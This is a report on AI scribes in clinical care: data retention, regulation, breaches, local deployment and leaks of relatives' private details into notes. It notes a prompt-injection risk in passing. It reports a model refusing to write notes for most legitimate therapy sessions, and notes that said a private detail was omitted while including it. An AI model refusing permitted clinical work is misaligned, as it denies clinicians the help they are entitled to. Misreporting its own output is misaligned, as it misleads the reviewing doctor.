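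In January 2026 NHS England opened a registry of scribe suppliers. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It does not endorse any of them, so each hospital still has to examine the evidence. Pilots may last up to four months, and the rules still apply during them. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, national planning guidance directs NHS organisations to deploy the technology "at pace", which puts the people reviewing a supplier's evidence under pressure to approve it.

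One requirement has since become looser. Surrey and Sussex LMCs told their members that the 2025 warning required at least the lowest class of medical device registration for any tool that summarised consultations. In a letter of 29 July 2026, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England told hospitals that some products that only transcribe, summarise and draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products that support diagnosis or treatment still are. NHS England's current guidance for technology leaders still has a passage that treats AI summarising as likely to make a product a medical device, which may confuse careful buyers.

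The data protection duties did not change. The July letter asks for the right to audit a supplier and to deal with changes throughout the contract, including updates to the supplier's AI model. Many contracts lack this right, which would let a hospital ask for new answers about storage and retention whenever the supplier switched models.

### Clinicians who use public chatbots

A doctor without an approved scribe can get a similar result by pasting rough notes or a transcript into a public chatbot. Consumer accounts normally don't include a business associate agreement, so an American doctor who pastes in Maria's details makes a disclosure that HIPAA does not permit. Deleting her name first doesn't solve this, because there may be only one 58-year-old woman with chest pain at the packing plant in her town. In Britain, the chatbot company would receive health data without instructions from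 any hospital.

Surveys are more useful for counting the clinicians who use such tools than for learning what they type into them. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British GPs in early 2024. Of these, 205 (20%) used generative AI tools in their practice, and 47 said they used them to write documentation after appointments. Patient details are hardest to leave out of documentation, but a GP could have asked for a letter template and filled in the details by hand. The figures are also old for such a fast-moving field.

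A more recent figure comes from Paubox, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells secure email to healthcare providers. *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* cites the firm's own finding that staff at 95% of organisations use AI tools in email, and that 16% of organisations never consulted their compliance team before enabling them. An organisation counts towards the 95% if even one employee uses these tools, including for harmless tasks such as fixing grammar. Nobody seems to have measured well how often clinicians give identifiable patient details to public chatbots.

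At a hospital in Ontario, an AI transcription tool caused a breach without anyone pasting anything into it. A doctor who had left the hospital still had one of its regular meetings in a personal calendar, and the doctor's tool joined the meeting by itself. It recorded the physicians discussing patients and emailed out a summary that included diagnoses and treatment notes. The hospital had never approved the tool, so no contract limited what it kept or whom it emailed.

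### How long to keep the audio

The longer a company keeps recordings, the more of them a thief can take at once. The 250 doctors in the damages example above see a million patients a year. If they record every visit, the scribe company holds roughly this many recordings at any moment:

| Time before deletion | Recordings held |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 5,500 |
| 14 days (Kaiser's stated limit) | 38,000 |
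| 30 days (about what Saucedo says Sharp's clinic told him) | 82,000 |
| 90 days (Microsoft's stated limit) | 247,000 |

Hospitals have good reasons not to delete every recording immediately. The doctor may not review the draft until the next day and may want to replay a passage. An auditor who wants to know how often the scribe invents or omits facts also needs the audio, because the transcript can contain the same mistakes as the note. NHS England lets organisations keep recordings for this purpose, but monitoring doesn't require a recording of every visit. A hospital could delete most recordings within days and keep a random one in a hundred for 90 days. That would leave about 2,500 to check, more than most hospitals have the staff to listen to.

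Some hospitals also ask the model supplier for "zero data retention", meaning that it processes the transcript, returns the draft and stores neither. Otherwise, suppliers often keep inputs for some weeks to look for misuse. Zero retention doesn't affect Maria's note, since the model needs the transcript only while writing it. But an attacker can still steal the audio from the scribe company if, for example, it keeps recordings for 90 days. The hospital also has few ways to check that the supplier stores nothing, so it has to rely on the contract and independent audits.

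A deletion schedule can fail in other ways. Lawsuits usually oblige both sides to preserve evidence. Hospitals also have to decide which transcripts, prompts and drafts belong to the legal medical record, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*. A hospital that counts the transcript as part of the record will have to keep it for years and produce it when asked.

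### Whether the patient can have the recording

In March 2026, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*, Gail Raphael asked for the audio of her visit and did not get it. Her request depended on that question of what belongs to the record. Washington's health records statute seems at first to favour her. The Washington State Legislature's published text defines health care information to include information "whether oral or recorded in any form or medium", and gives providers 15 working days to answer a request.

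But the statute also lets a provider withhold information that it compiled and used solely for administrative purposes. The judge put the audio in that category and, according to the American Medical Association's summary, likened it to handwritten notes. On this view, the signed note is the medical record, and the recording is like a page of jottings that a doctor may throw away after writing up the visit.

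There is a practical case for the ruling, because if every recording belonged to the medical record, clinics would have to keep huge amounts of intimate audio for years, which would be worse for most patients' privacy. But the comparison with handwritten notes is weak, since a recording has everything the patient said, not only what the doctor chose to write down. The software also writes the note from the audio, and other doctors will rely on that note, so it is hard to see the audio's purpose as solely administrative. The ruling also has the odd result that, while the audio exists, the scribe company holds a copy of Raphael's conversation that Raphael has no right to hear.

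Federal law could lead to a different answer, because HIPAA has its own right of access to records that providers use to make decisions about a patient. HHS has just issued a final rule revising the Privacy Rule after almost six years, according to Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*. ADA News' *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices’ records access requirements* (2026) gives the publication date as 19 November 2026. The rule shortens the deadline for giving patients their records from 30 days to 15, according to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The shorter deadline helps patients get scribe audio only if the audio counts as part of the record. Even then, a clinic that deletes recordings after 14 days could lose one before its answer was due, unless it stopped the deletion when the request arrived.

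Under NHS England's guidance, patients have a right to copies of the audio, transcript and note for as long as the organisation holds them. Once a patient asks, the organisation must pause any deletion of that patient's data and respond within one month. Patients have to ask quickly, though, before the clinic deletes the audio.

### Documented breaches

The clearest evidence of harm comes from companies that handle health data for others. In 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims. The breach affected about 190 million people, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) describes it as the largest breach of protected health data in US history. The attackers used stolen credentials to get in through a portal that had no multi-factor authentication, a safeguard that the delayed Security Rule would make mandatory.

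Nuance, the Microsoft subsidiary behind the Dragon products, had two breaches in 2023. In the first, hackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program that Nuance used but did not make. *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a page by Glacis, which sells AI compliance services, reports that this breach affected 1.23 million patients of 14 healthcare clients and led to an $8.5 million settlement. Later that year, a former Nuance employee accessed data on more than a million patients of Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, two days after being fired. Nuance has far more security staff than a typical scribe start-up. A business associate agreement lets the hospital hold the company responsible for such a breach, but it doesn't prevent one.

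These breaches exposed names, contact details and treatment or billing data, not recordings of visits. A large theft of exam-room audio from a scribe company is plausible but still hypothetical. The same is true of an attack NHS England warns about, in which hidden instructions in the text a model reads trick it into revealing personal data.

The theft of therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, gives some idea of the harm that stolen conversations could cause. In 2020, a hacker who had copied the notes published some of them and emailed individual patients to demand money for keeping the rest private. The notes were therapists' summaries, and full recordings would have contained much more.

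## Keeping the model inside the hospital or on the doctor's device

A hospital that runs its own scribe keeps Maria's recording away from the scribe company, and sometimes from the cloud host and the model supplier too, so they can't lose it or use it for something else. That would satisfy most of the 61 New York patients who did not want a scribe company to have their data. The recording could still be stolen from the hospital, as happened at Vastaamo, the patients' own therapy provider, and the recording laws would still apply.

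### Three places to run the model

In the first arrangement, the hospital rents computers in a commercial data centre and runs the scribe in a private cloud account that it controls. The language model can be a closed one such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose owner does not release it for others to run. Maria's audio leaves the building but goes to the hospital's own account, not a scribe company's. The hospital still needs contracts with the cloud host and the model supplier.

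The other two arrangements are forms of local deployment, which means running the model on computers that the healthcare organisation or clinician controls. Both require an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers learned during training) anyone can download. The hospital can run such a model on servers in its own data centre, or the doctor can run a much smaller one on a laptop or phone.

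| Where the model runs | What leaves the building | Hardware | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cloud account | Audio and transcript, to rented servers | Ordinary computers; the cloud company owns the AI chips | The cloud company runs the machines; the hospital runs the application and decides who has access |
| Hospital servers | Nothing, if the network blocks outgoing traffic | From one graphics card to a server with eight | The hospital's IT staff, including all updates |
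| Clinician's device | Nothing until the note goes to the record system | A few gigabytes of free memory | The clinician, or whoever supplies the app |

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if it fits in the memory of the graphics processors that do the calculations. A rough estimate takes one multiplication:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 16-bit precision each parameter takes 2 bytes, and at 4-bit precision it takes half a byte. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that gives

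- 27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB at 16-bit precision
- 27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB at 4-bit precision

Researchers now commonly run models of about this size on their own machines. Most of the models in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) have between 12 and 31 billion parameters. A good consumer graphics card has 24 GB of memory, so only the 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model fits. Going from 16 to 4 bits rounds every parameter and loses some accuracy, so a hospital should test the rounded version rather than rely on published scores for the full one.

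| Model | Parameters | 16-bit | 4-bit | Hardware that holds the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | Laptop or phone |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | One 24 GB card |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | One 40 GB card, barely |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 118 GB | Two 80 GB cards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | Five or more 80 GB cards |

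These figures cover only the parameters. The system also needs working memory for each transcript it is processing, and a few gigabytes for speech recognition.

University Hospital Bonn runs the largest model in the table, DeepSeek-R1. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) describe a single server with eight 80 GB graphics cards, which have 640 GB of memory in all. DeepSeek-R1 needs 671 GB even at 8 bits per weight, so they used a version rounded to fewer bits.

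*Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed cost estimates. It puts a 32-billion-parameter model at 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year (very roughly $14,000 to $43,000) and the 671-billion-parameter one at 2 million yuan or more (about $280,000). Two of its authors work for a company that sells hospital AI, and its figure of 160 GB of graphics memory for the largest model can't be right, because even the 4-bit version needs more than twice that. The costs are best read as orders of magnitude.

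A scribe must also write notes as fast as the clinic needs them. Bonn's server produced about 25 tokens (word fragments) a second after a wait of about three seconds. A typical note of 490 tokens would take 23 seconds, and longer in practice because DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning first. The 250 doctors in the earlier example, with 20 visits a day each, would need about 625 notes an hour, with four being written at any moment on average and more when many appointments end together. Bonn's server received 40 requests in its busiest hour. One such server might handle 250 doctors, but the Bonn trial did not test a load close to that.

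### Scribes in a private cloud

Alberta Health Services, which provides public health care for about 5 million people in western Canada, has the largest well-documented in-house AI scribe. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes how four emergency physicians and two engineers designed it with a small team. The researchers published the code for Berta, and the health service runs a closed version that shares part of that code. In the pilot, the speech recognition program WhisperX transcribed the conversation and a private-cloud GPT-4o wrote the note, all inside the health service's account with the data company Snowflake. The researchers write that no audio or text left the health service's firewall, though in a cloud system a firewall surrounds an account rather than a physical building.

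Between November 2024 and July 2025, 197 emergency physicians used the scribe for 21,548 sessions, each covering one patient encounter. An earlier version of the paper, *Berta* (2026), reported 198 physicians and 22,148 sessions, a difference too small to matter. The 105 urban and rural facilities mentioned in both versions are the main workplaces that the doctors registered. The system did not record where each session took place.

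Operating costs came to less than $30 per physician per month, while commercial scribes cost from $99 to more than $600. The $30 covers servers, storage and use of the language model, but no staff. Building the system took about 13 person-months of engineering, and one developer has maintained it since, with some help from existing IT staff. If that developer costs $150,000 a year, maintenance adds $63 a month for each of the 197 pilot physicians, for a total of up to $93, which is just below the price of the cheapest commercial product. Spread over the 738 people who used the scribe in August 2026, the same cost adds $17 each. An in-house scribe can therefore save money for a province, but it may not for a single department.

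Vaid and colleagues did not formally evaluate the notes, and the little evidence they have on quality is discouraging. About 70 physicians rated ten statements about the scribe in a survey, and they agreed least with the one on documentation quality (a median of 2 out of 5, or "somewhat true"). They gave privacy and data security a 4. The doctors also had to copy each note into the record system by hand, which may have worsened their view of the tool. Use has still grown without any mandate, to about 25,000 sessions in August 2026, so evidently many doctors find the drafts worth correcting.

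Alberta's experience also can't show how well open-weight models write notes, since the pilot used GPT-4o and the health service now relies mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. Berta's public code works with open-weight models, even on a single workstation. In the earlier version, the team suggested that a technically inclined physician could run it that way at no monthly cost. In Britain, that physician would still have to complete the safety and data protection assessments that Essex LMC describes. As of October 2026, the team knew of no other organisation using Berta in sustained practice.

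Singapore's National University Health System built its own AI scribe more because of the law than because of cost. *The MediVoice implementation journey* reports that the health system had to keep identifiable health data in accredited local infrastructure, which ruled out commercial vendors. Its scribe uses Claude 3.5 and Amazon's speech recognition in a private cloud in Singapore that is cut off from the internet.

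*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an in-house scribe at another Singapore hospital, Singapore General Hospital. Observers timed 169 consultations held by nine clinicians, who used the scribe in about half of them. Documentation time fell 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but total time per patient did not change significantly. The clinicians were experienced users who chose which of their sessions were observed, so other doctors might gain less. The scribe, which uses GPT-4o, transcribes as people speak and stores no recording. This removes the risk of stolen audio, but it also means that notes can't be checked against a recording.

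### Open-weight models on hospital servers

Chinese hospitals have been quick to install open-weight models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 58 deployments in 48 of the country's top 100 hospitals, based on a search of their websites and WeChat accounts up to June of that year. Of these deployments, 37 ran privately, and the hospitals did not disclose the arrangement for the other 21. Clinical documentation was an intended use in 29.

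The size of the model a hospital used depended on its budget. Lv and colleagues found that five of the six top-ranked hospitals that named a version used the full 671-billion-parameter model. Only two of ten lower-ranked hospitals did, and the rest chose versions with 70 or 32 billion parameters. Hospitals kept the models in-house partly because of policy and partly because it is difficult to remove identifying details from patient records.

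All of this comes from the hospitals' own announcements, which are good evidence that a hospital can install a large model within weeks but poor evidence that the model writes good notes. Only 21 of the 58 announcements mentioned any assessment before launch, and none gave details. Jiang and colleagues also do not separate scribes that listen to visits from tools for other paperwork.

Bonn published more about how well its system worked. For a week in July 2025, 22 radiologists could use the hospital's model for ten prepared tasks. They gave its translations a median quality rating of 9.5 out of 10 and its language corrections 8.5. Conclusions it drafted from the findings in a scan report got 6.0, and 3 of the 16 people who tried this task saw at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm a patient if left uncorrected. A visit note involves both rewording and drawing conclusions.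 The model only has to condense what Maria says about lifting crates, but if her doctor never voices a judgement, it would have to draw its own conclusion to write an Assessment section. The pilot was short, relied on users to notice errors, and did not involve recorded conversations.

Running the model in-house also lets a hospital decide when the model changes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) limited its diagnostic aid to open-weight models, partly so that the version could be frozen. A hospital that has checked 500 notes from one version can keep using that version, whereas a cloud supplier may retire a version it hosts. But the hospital has to test and install any better version itself.

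### Models on the doctor's own device

The smallest scribe models run inside a web browser. In *Preserving Privacy, Increasing Accessibility, and Reducing Cost*, Thomas, Mudgal and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters and is very small by current standards. They used 1,500 synthetic pairs of transcript and note, all about endocrinology, the treatment of hormone disorders such as diabetes. In the main test, a larger model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the notes for 140 cases adapted from ACI-Bench, a public set of role-played consultations.

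| Notes out of 140 with | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Major invented facts | 85 | 35 |
| Major omissions | 107 | 21 |
| No invented facts at all | 9 | 23 |
| No omissions at all | 0 | 2 |

This is a big improvement for a few hours of training on made-up data, but one note in four still contains a major invented fact. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about five such notes without knowing which, and so would have to check every sentence of all 20 against memory. That could easily take longer than typing the notes. Only 2 of the 140 notes were complete, and omissions are harder to spot than inventions because the doctor has to notice something that isn't there. At this error rate, the model might be useful for laying out a draft that the doctor largely rewrites, but not for producing notes a doctor can skim and sign.

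The model did much better on the team's own test set, with major inventions in 5 of 100 notes. But that set was synthetic and made for the same project, so it probably resembled the training data more than real clinic conversations would. Both tests also started from finished transcripts, and a real visit would add speech recognition errors. Four of the six authors had a commercial interest in the result. Two own a company that generates synthetic training data, and two work for one that develops on-device models. Johnson Thomas, the endocrinologist on the team, declared no relevant interests. The team has published the model and the test data, so others can check the counts.

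Small models do better when the task is narrower. *MDwAIstScheduler* (Mardian and Liu, 2026) describes a belt-worn device that listens to the physician and extracts orders, prescriptions, vital signs and similar items for the record system without sending audio or text to the cloud. Its language model has 1.7 billion parameters. On 98 test utterances, an automatic grader accepted 48% of its results before fine-tuning and 98% after, compared with 86% for an untuned model nearly five times the size. However, the utterances were single statements in a clinician's style, such as an order for a blood test. The device does not write a narrative of the visit, and the researchers have not yet tested it with practising physicians.

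Speech recognition is also moving onto local machines, but its error rates are high in difficult settings. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes a system that transcribed and processed breast cancer team meetings on equipment inside the institution. NVIDIA's Parakeet had a word error rate of 37% and Whisper 39%, but Whisper kept more of the clinical terms, which matter more for treatment than the overall error rate. A meeting of several specialists is probably harder to transcribe than a visit with one patient. Adapting the recogniser to a clinic's own vocabulary could help. *Efficient domain-adaptation of Whisper on resource constrained devices* (2026) reports that this can now be done on the device itself, though the work did not involve clinical speech.

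### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Two 2026 studies compared open-weight and closed models on writing notes from conversations. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) gave three models the same 326 conversations, 250 synthetic and 76 acted. The score averages seven automatic measures of similarity to a reference note, including the ROUGE measures described earlier. Two AI graders also marked each note from 1 to 5.

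*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 45 real rehabilitation sessions from one site. It measured recall, the share of the therapist's note that also appears in the model's draft, separately for medical concepts and individual facts.

| Measure | Closed model | Large open-weight model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
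| Text similarity, 0 to 1 (Faisal) | GPT-5.4: 0.515 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0.506 | Gemma-4-E4B: 0.498 |
| Grade from GPT-5.4 mini (Faisal) | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.95 |
| Grade from Gemma-4-E4B (Faisal) | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.38 |
| Concept recall (Hossain and colleagues) | GPT-5 Pro: 48.6% | Qwen3-235B: 45.7% | Qwen2.5-32B: 35.7% |
| Fact recall (Hossain and colleagues) | GPT-5 Pro: 43.4% | Qwen3-235B: about 38.9% | Qwen2.5-32B: 24.8% |

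The best open-weight model is close behind in every row. Faisal's graders could have been biased toward their own makers' models, but the Gemma grader ranked Gemma's notes last, which makes the ranking more believable. Settings mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.4's similarity score fell to 0.454, below both open-weight models, when Faisal switched on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

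Results were similar on related clinical tasks. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested models on diagnosis, discharge, medication and treatment. In English, the open-weight GLM-5 scored 69.4%, compared with 68.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.1% for GPT-5.4.

The two note-writing comparisons gave different results for models that a small clinic could afford. In Faisal's test, the small Gemma model was only slightly behind. In the real therapy sessions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model found little more than half as many facts as GPT-5 Pro. Part of the difference is because Qwen2.5-32B is an older model, but more of it is probably because acted conversations are easier than real ones. Qwen3-235B recovered 83% of the facts in ACI-Bench's reference notes but only about 39% in the real sessions. Therapists also write down much that nobody says aloud, such as how steadily a patient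 walks. Of the 862 facts in their notes, 475 had no support in the transcript, and no model that works from audio alone could be expected to find them. A clinic with one graphics card most needs to know how well a 2026 model of around 30 billion parameters does on real visits, which neither comparison tested.

A hospital can narrow the gap with a second pass over the draft. Hossain and colleagues had software list the medical concepts in the transcript, find those missing from the draft and tell the model to add them. This raised Qwen3-235B's concept recall to 50.2%, above GPT-5 Pro's first draft, and its fact recall to 41.6%. It also made the notes longer, and about a quarter of the facts added across the three open-weight models had no clear support in the transcript. When the team gave Qwen3-235B a prompt written for primary care, it refused to write notes for 28 of the 45 sessions on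 the grounds that they weren't valid clinical encounters. The team had to add a paragraph that named the setting and forbade refusals, a problem that a commercial supplier would normally handle.

Fine-tuning on the hospital's own records is another way to make up for a model's small size. A Swiss hospital did this for German discharge notes, which summarise a stay from the written record. In blind ratings by doctors, reported in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B scored higher than larger models without such training. The doctors often disagreed, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) used only 200 annotated notes to improve small local models at extracting findings from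 dental notes. But training on patient records requires permission for their secondary use.

### How a local system can still leak

A language model needs a program to serve it, a web page for users, a login system and many smaller components, most of which come from the internet. Nowak and colleagues warn that any of these, or the file that holds the model itself, could contain malicious code. A hospital that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers could therefore still leak its transcripts to outsiders.

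The Bonn system is designed to stop an attacker who gets into one component from sending anything out. A gateway passes staff requests from the hospital's internal network to the web page and the model, which sit on a separate network with no route to the outside. When the system has to reach another hospital service, for example to check a login, it uses a connection restricted to one fixed address. A monitor keeps testing whether a forbidden connection has become possible, and if so, the software shuts itself down. The system passed all of its automated tests, and the monitor detected no breach during the pilot week. These were the builders' own tests, but the hospital's information security officer also required a live audit, and the code is public. The system now serves a hospital with more than 10,000 employees.

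Blocking outgoing traffic does not stop misuse by people who have access. A fired hospital employee could do what the fired Nuance employee did. Bonn admits only staff who have completed a course on AI, and it ties their access to the hospital's central staff directory, so closing an employee's account there should end access to the model too. With a scribe, each doctor should also see only their own patients' visits, and the hospital needs a log of who opened which visits to find staff who look at others. Such logs can be a sensitive matter because Bonn's works council, which represents employees, approved the system only on condition that the hospital did not monitor staff through usage statistics.

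Stored text and audio are the largest remaining risk. Questions to the model, its answers and the server's logs can contain patient details, and they accumulate unless someone limits how long they are kept. Bonn's data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days. Alberta keeps its recordings for the duration of the project unless the physician deletes them. Physicians deleted 17% of recordings in the pilot. If they have continued at that rate, the health service still holds about 130,000 of the 157,000 sessions recorded by the end of August 2026. That is more than a scribe company with a 30-day limit would hold for 250 busy doctors. Vaid and colleagues have a reason to keep the audio because they regard it as a possible resource for research, subject to consent and ethical approval.

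A doctor's own device has weaknesses that a locked server room does not. Someone can steal the laptop, its backups may copy notes to a personal cloud account, and a browser-based scribe usually loads its code from a website whose owner could change it. Some apps also switch between local and cloud models. The psychiatric tool in *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) drafts SOAP notes from details the clinician enters and shows "Cloud AI" or "Private AI" under each answer. The label is accurate, but it appears only with the finished answer, after any cloud request has already left the device.

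## Private details that end up in the note

A hospital can run its scribe on a locked server, delete the audio the same day and still breach someone's privacy, because other people will read the note. Maria's note goes to the cardiologist who takes her referral, the staff who code the visit for billing and possibly her insurer. If the draft mentions her brother's addiction and the doctor misses the line when signing, anyone who receives the note can read about it. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard doesn't apply to what the cardiologist receives.

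### Privacy as a question of who tells whom

Researchers often describe this problem in terms of contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Barth and colleagues gave it a formal version with five parts in 2006, according to *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026). The parts are the person the information is about, the sender, the receiver, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "only for treatment". Every setting has its own norms for these, and information that travels against the norms breaches someone's privacy. The same fact can therefore be harmless on one route and a breach on another:

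| Who passes on the brother's addiction | To whom | For what purpose | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Her doctor | To explain why she sleeps badly | Yes |
| The brother's doctor | An addiction clinic | To treat him | Yes |
| Maria's doctor, through the note | A cardiologist | To investigate her chest pain | No |
| Maria's doctor, through the note | Her insurer | To pay for the ECG | No |

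Much privacy software instead treats certain items, such as names and dates, as sensitive wherever they appear. That doesn't work for a clinical note, which has to include Maria's name. Removing her brother's name wouldn't protect him either, because anyone who knows the family would know who "the patient's brother" is.

### Family history or gossip

If Maria had said that her brother had a heart attack at 45, the doctor would want that in the note, because early heart disease in a close relative makes a cardiac cause of her chest pain more likely. His addiction is irrelevant to the chest pain. It is somewhat relevant to her sleep, but "family stress" covers that. It would matter more if the doctor were about to prescribe a sleeping pill that can cause dependence, because the risk of addiction runs partly in families. Even then, "family history of addiction" would be enough, without specifying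 which relative. So whether the detail belongs in the note can depend on a decision that the doctor makes in the last minute of the visit or never mentions aloud.

HHS treats family history in a patient's record as protected health information about the patient, so Maria can see it, ask for corrections and authorise its release, but her brother can't.

Of the 17 Toronto-area family doctors in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, ten described unintended content in notes written by commercial scribes. One doctor's patient mentioned that his wife's leg hurt too, and the scribe put her leg pain in his note. These doctors used products from late 2024. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, published in July 2025, tested six products and found that only one effectively filtered out interruptions and extraneous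 conversation.

A scribe can also attach the detail to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that when software confuses who said what, it can record family history as the patient's own. Maria's note would then show an addiction she doesn't have, which could make the next doctor reluctant to give her strong pain relief.

### A test with 420 conversations

The most thorough measurement comes from *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (Chim, Pearson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Queen Mary University of London, NHS England and the Alan Turing Institute. They took ten adult patients from ACI-Bench, the set of role-played consultations described earlier, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each transcript so that the patient also disclosed something private about another person. That person was a child, parent,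 sibling or cousin, partner, friend, or someone from work or school, and the topic was a stigmatised illness, mental health, past relationships, religion, politics, sex life or lifestyle. Ten patients, six relationships and seven topics gave 420 transcripts. None of the disclosures was relevant to the visit, so any that reached the note counted as a leak.

Six models wrote notes from every transcript. The researchers used a basic prompt for a clinical note and variants that added the SOAP format, an instruction to include only information relevant to the patient's care, or both. The resulting 10,000 or so notes were too many to read, so the researchers used software to look for sentences close in meaning to the planted topic. They called a leak specific if the sentence also gave the person's name or relationship to the patient.

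A researcher checked 100 of the leaks that the software had flagged and confirmed 86, a precision of 86%. The software's estimated recall, the share of real leaks it caught, was 84%. False alarms and missed leaks nearly cancel out, because if 100 flagged notes contain 86 real leaks, and those are 84% of the total, the true number is about 102. The recall figure is less certain than the precision because it is based on 100 cases that the software had passed as clean. The software passed most notes, so each missed leak in that small sample represents many others.

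The table gives the percentage of SOAP notes with any leak and, in brackets, the percentage with a specific leak. The last two columns show the results after the model edited its own note.

| Model | No privacy instruction | Instruction in the prompt | Edited "to preserve privacy" | Edited for relevance to care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 (15) | 13 (7) | 33 (18) | 5 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 (14) | 9 (2) | 20 (6) | 6 (0) |
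| Mixtral 8×7B | 28 (18) | 21 (11) | 19 (8) | 2 (1) |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 24 (16) | 18 (10) | 22 (12) | 3 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 (5) | 7 (1) | 12 (3) | 3 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 (7) | 7 (0) | 18 (4) | 3 (0) |

Every model included private details in its notes. The two closed models, both from Anthropic, did so less than the four open-weight ones, and mostly in vague terms. Hospitals that choose open-weight models to keep recordings in-house may therefore protect the patient's audio better but expose more private information about the patient's relatives.

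The privacy instruction cut specific leaks from about 15% of notes to 7%, averaged over all six models and both formats, and it helped in the notes of all ten patients. It helped some models much less. Without the SOAP format, Mixtral 8×22B leaked in 36% of notes before the instruction and 33% after it.

Without a privacy instruction, requiring the SOAP format reduced leaks from two of the open-weight models, made no difference to the other two and increased them for both Claude models, from 7% to 14% for Haiku and from 13% to 20% for Sonnet. Chim and colleagues suspect that the Subjective section, where doctors record family and social circumstances, leads models to include such details. A follow-up analysis supports this, because only the Claude models placed a larger share of their leaks in that kind of section when they had to use the format.

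Health and lifestyle details ended up in the note most often, and details about sex life least often. The detail most likely to leak was the mental health of the patient's child, which a doctor might easily see as relevant background.

The researchers also asked each model whether it was acceptable for a clinician to share such information through the patient's record. The models answered "no", which was always the expected answer, 83% to 100% of the time. Sonnet answered "no" every time, yet a fifth of its SOAP notes leaked private information when the prompt had no privacy instruction. A good score on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep private details out of its notes, especially since a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

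Occasionally, a note included a private detail along with a statement that it had been left out. In one draft, the model wrote that the patient's remarks about the mental health of Lisa from accounting were irrelevant and had been omitted. In the main tests, this happened in at most about 1% of any model's notes.

### Writing first, editing second

The researchers then had the model write the note as usual and edit it in response to a second prompt. When they asked in the second prompt for a note that "only includes information relevant to the patient's care", leaks fell to between 2% and 6%, and specific leaks almost disappeared. When they asked only for an edit "to preserve privacy", leaks stayed close to the level with no privacy instruction and rose for the smallest model.

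Contextual integrity helps explain the difference. "Preserve privacy" leaves out who will read the note and why. Given that instruction, the models tended to blur identities, for instance by changing "his mother" to "a family member", but keep the irrelevant story. The longer wording includes the purpose, and with it the models tended to delete the whole passage. More pointed instructions, including one to remove every reference to people other than the patient, also did worse than the one about relevance.

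Sonnet's notes contained 82% of the facts in the clinicians' reference notes before the editing step and 69% after it. Chim and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it looks larger than that, and some of the missing facts were probably worth keeping. The test doesn't show whether editing would also delete a relevant detail, such as a brother's early heart attack, because every planted detail was irrelevant by design. A hospital should test that before it starts using such a step, with cases where the relative's illness matters.

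Another method kept more of the note. The researchers let the model put miscellaneous material in a section headed "Other", which ordinary software then deleted. Combined with the privacy instruction, this cut Sonnet's leak rate to 6% while the note kept 81% of the reference facts. It worked less well for the smallest Llama model, which still leaked in 14% of notes. The deletion also has to work every time, because the notes leaked far more than usual before it.

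The Toronto study recommends that scribes flag incidental mentions of relatives and friends for the doctor to review. That seems the better approach for cases like Maria's, because the doctor knows whether a sleeping pill is an option and the software may not. Flagging gives the doctor more to check, but a highlighted line takes only a few seconds to judge, and a doctor skimming the note may miss an unmarked one.

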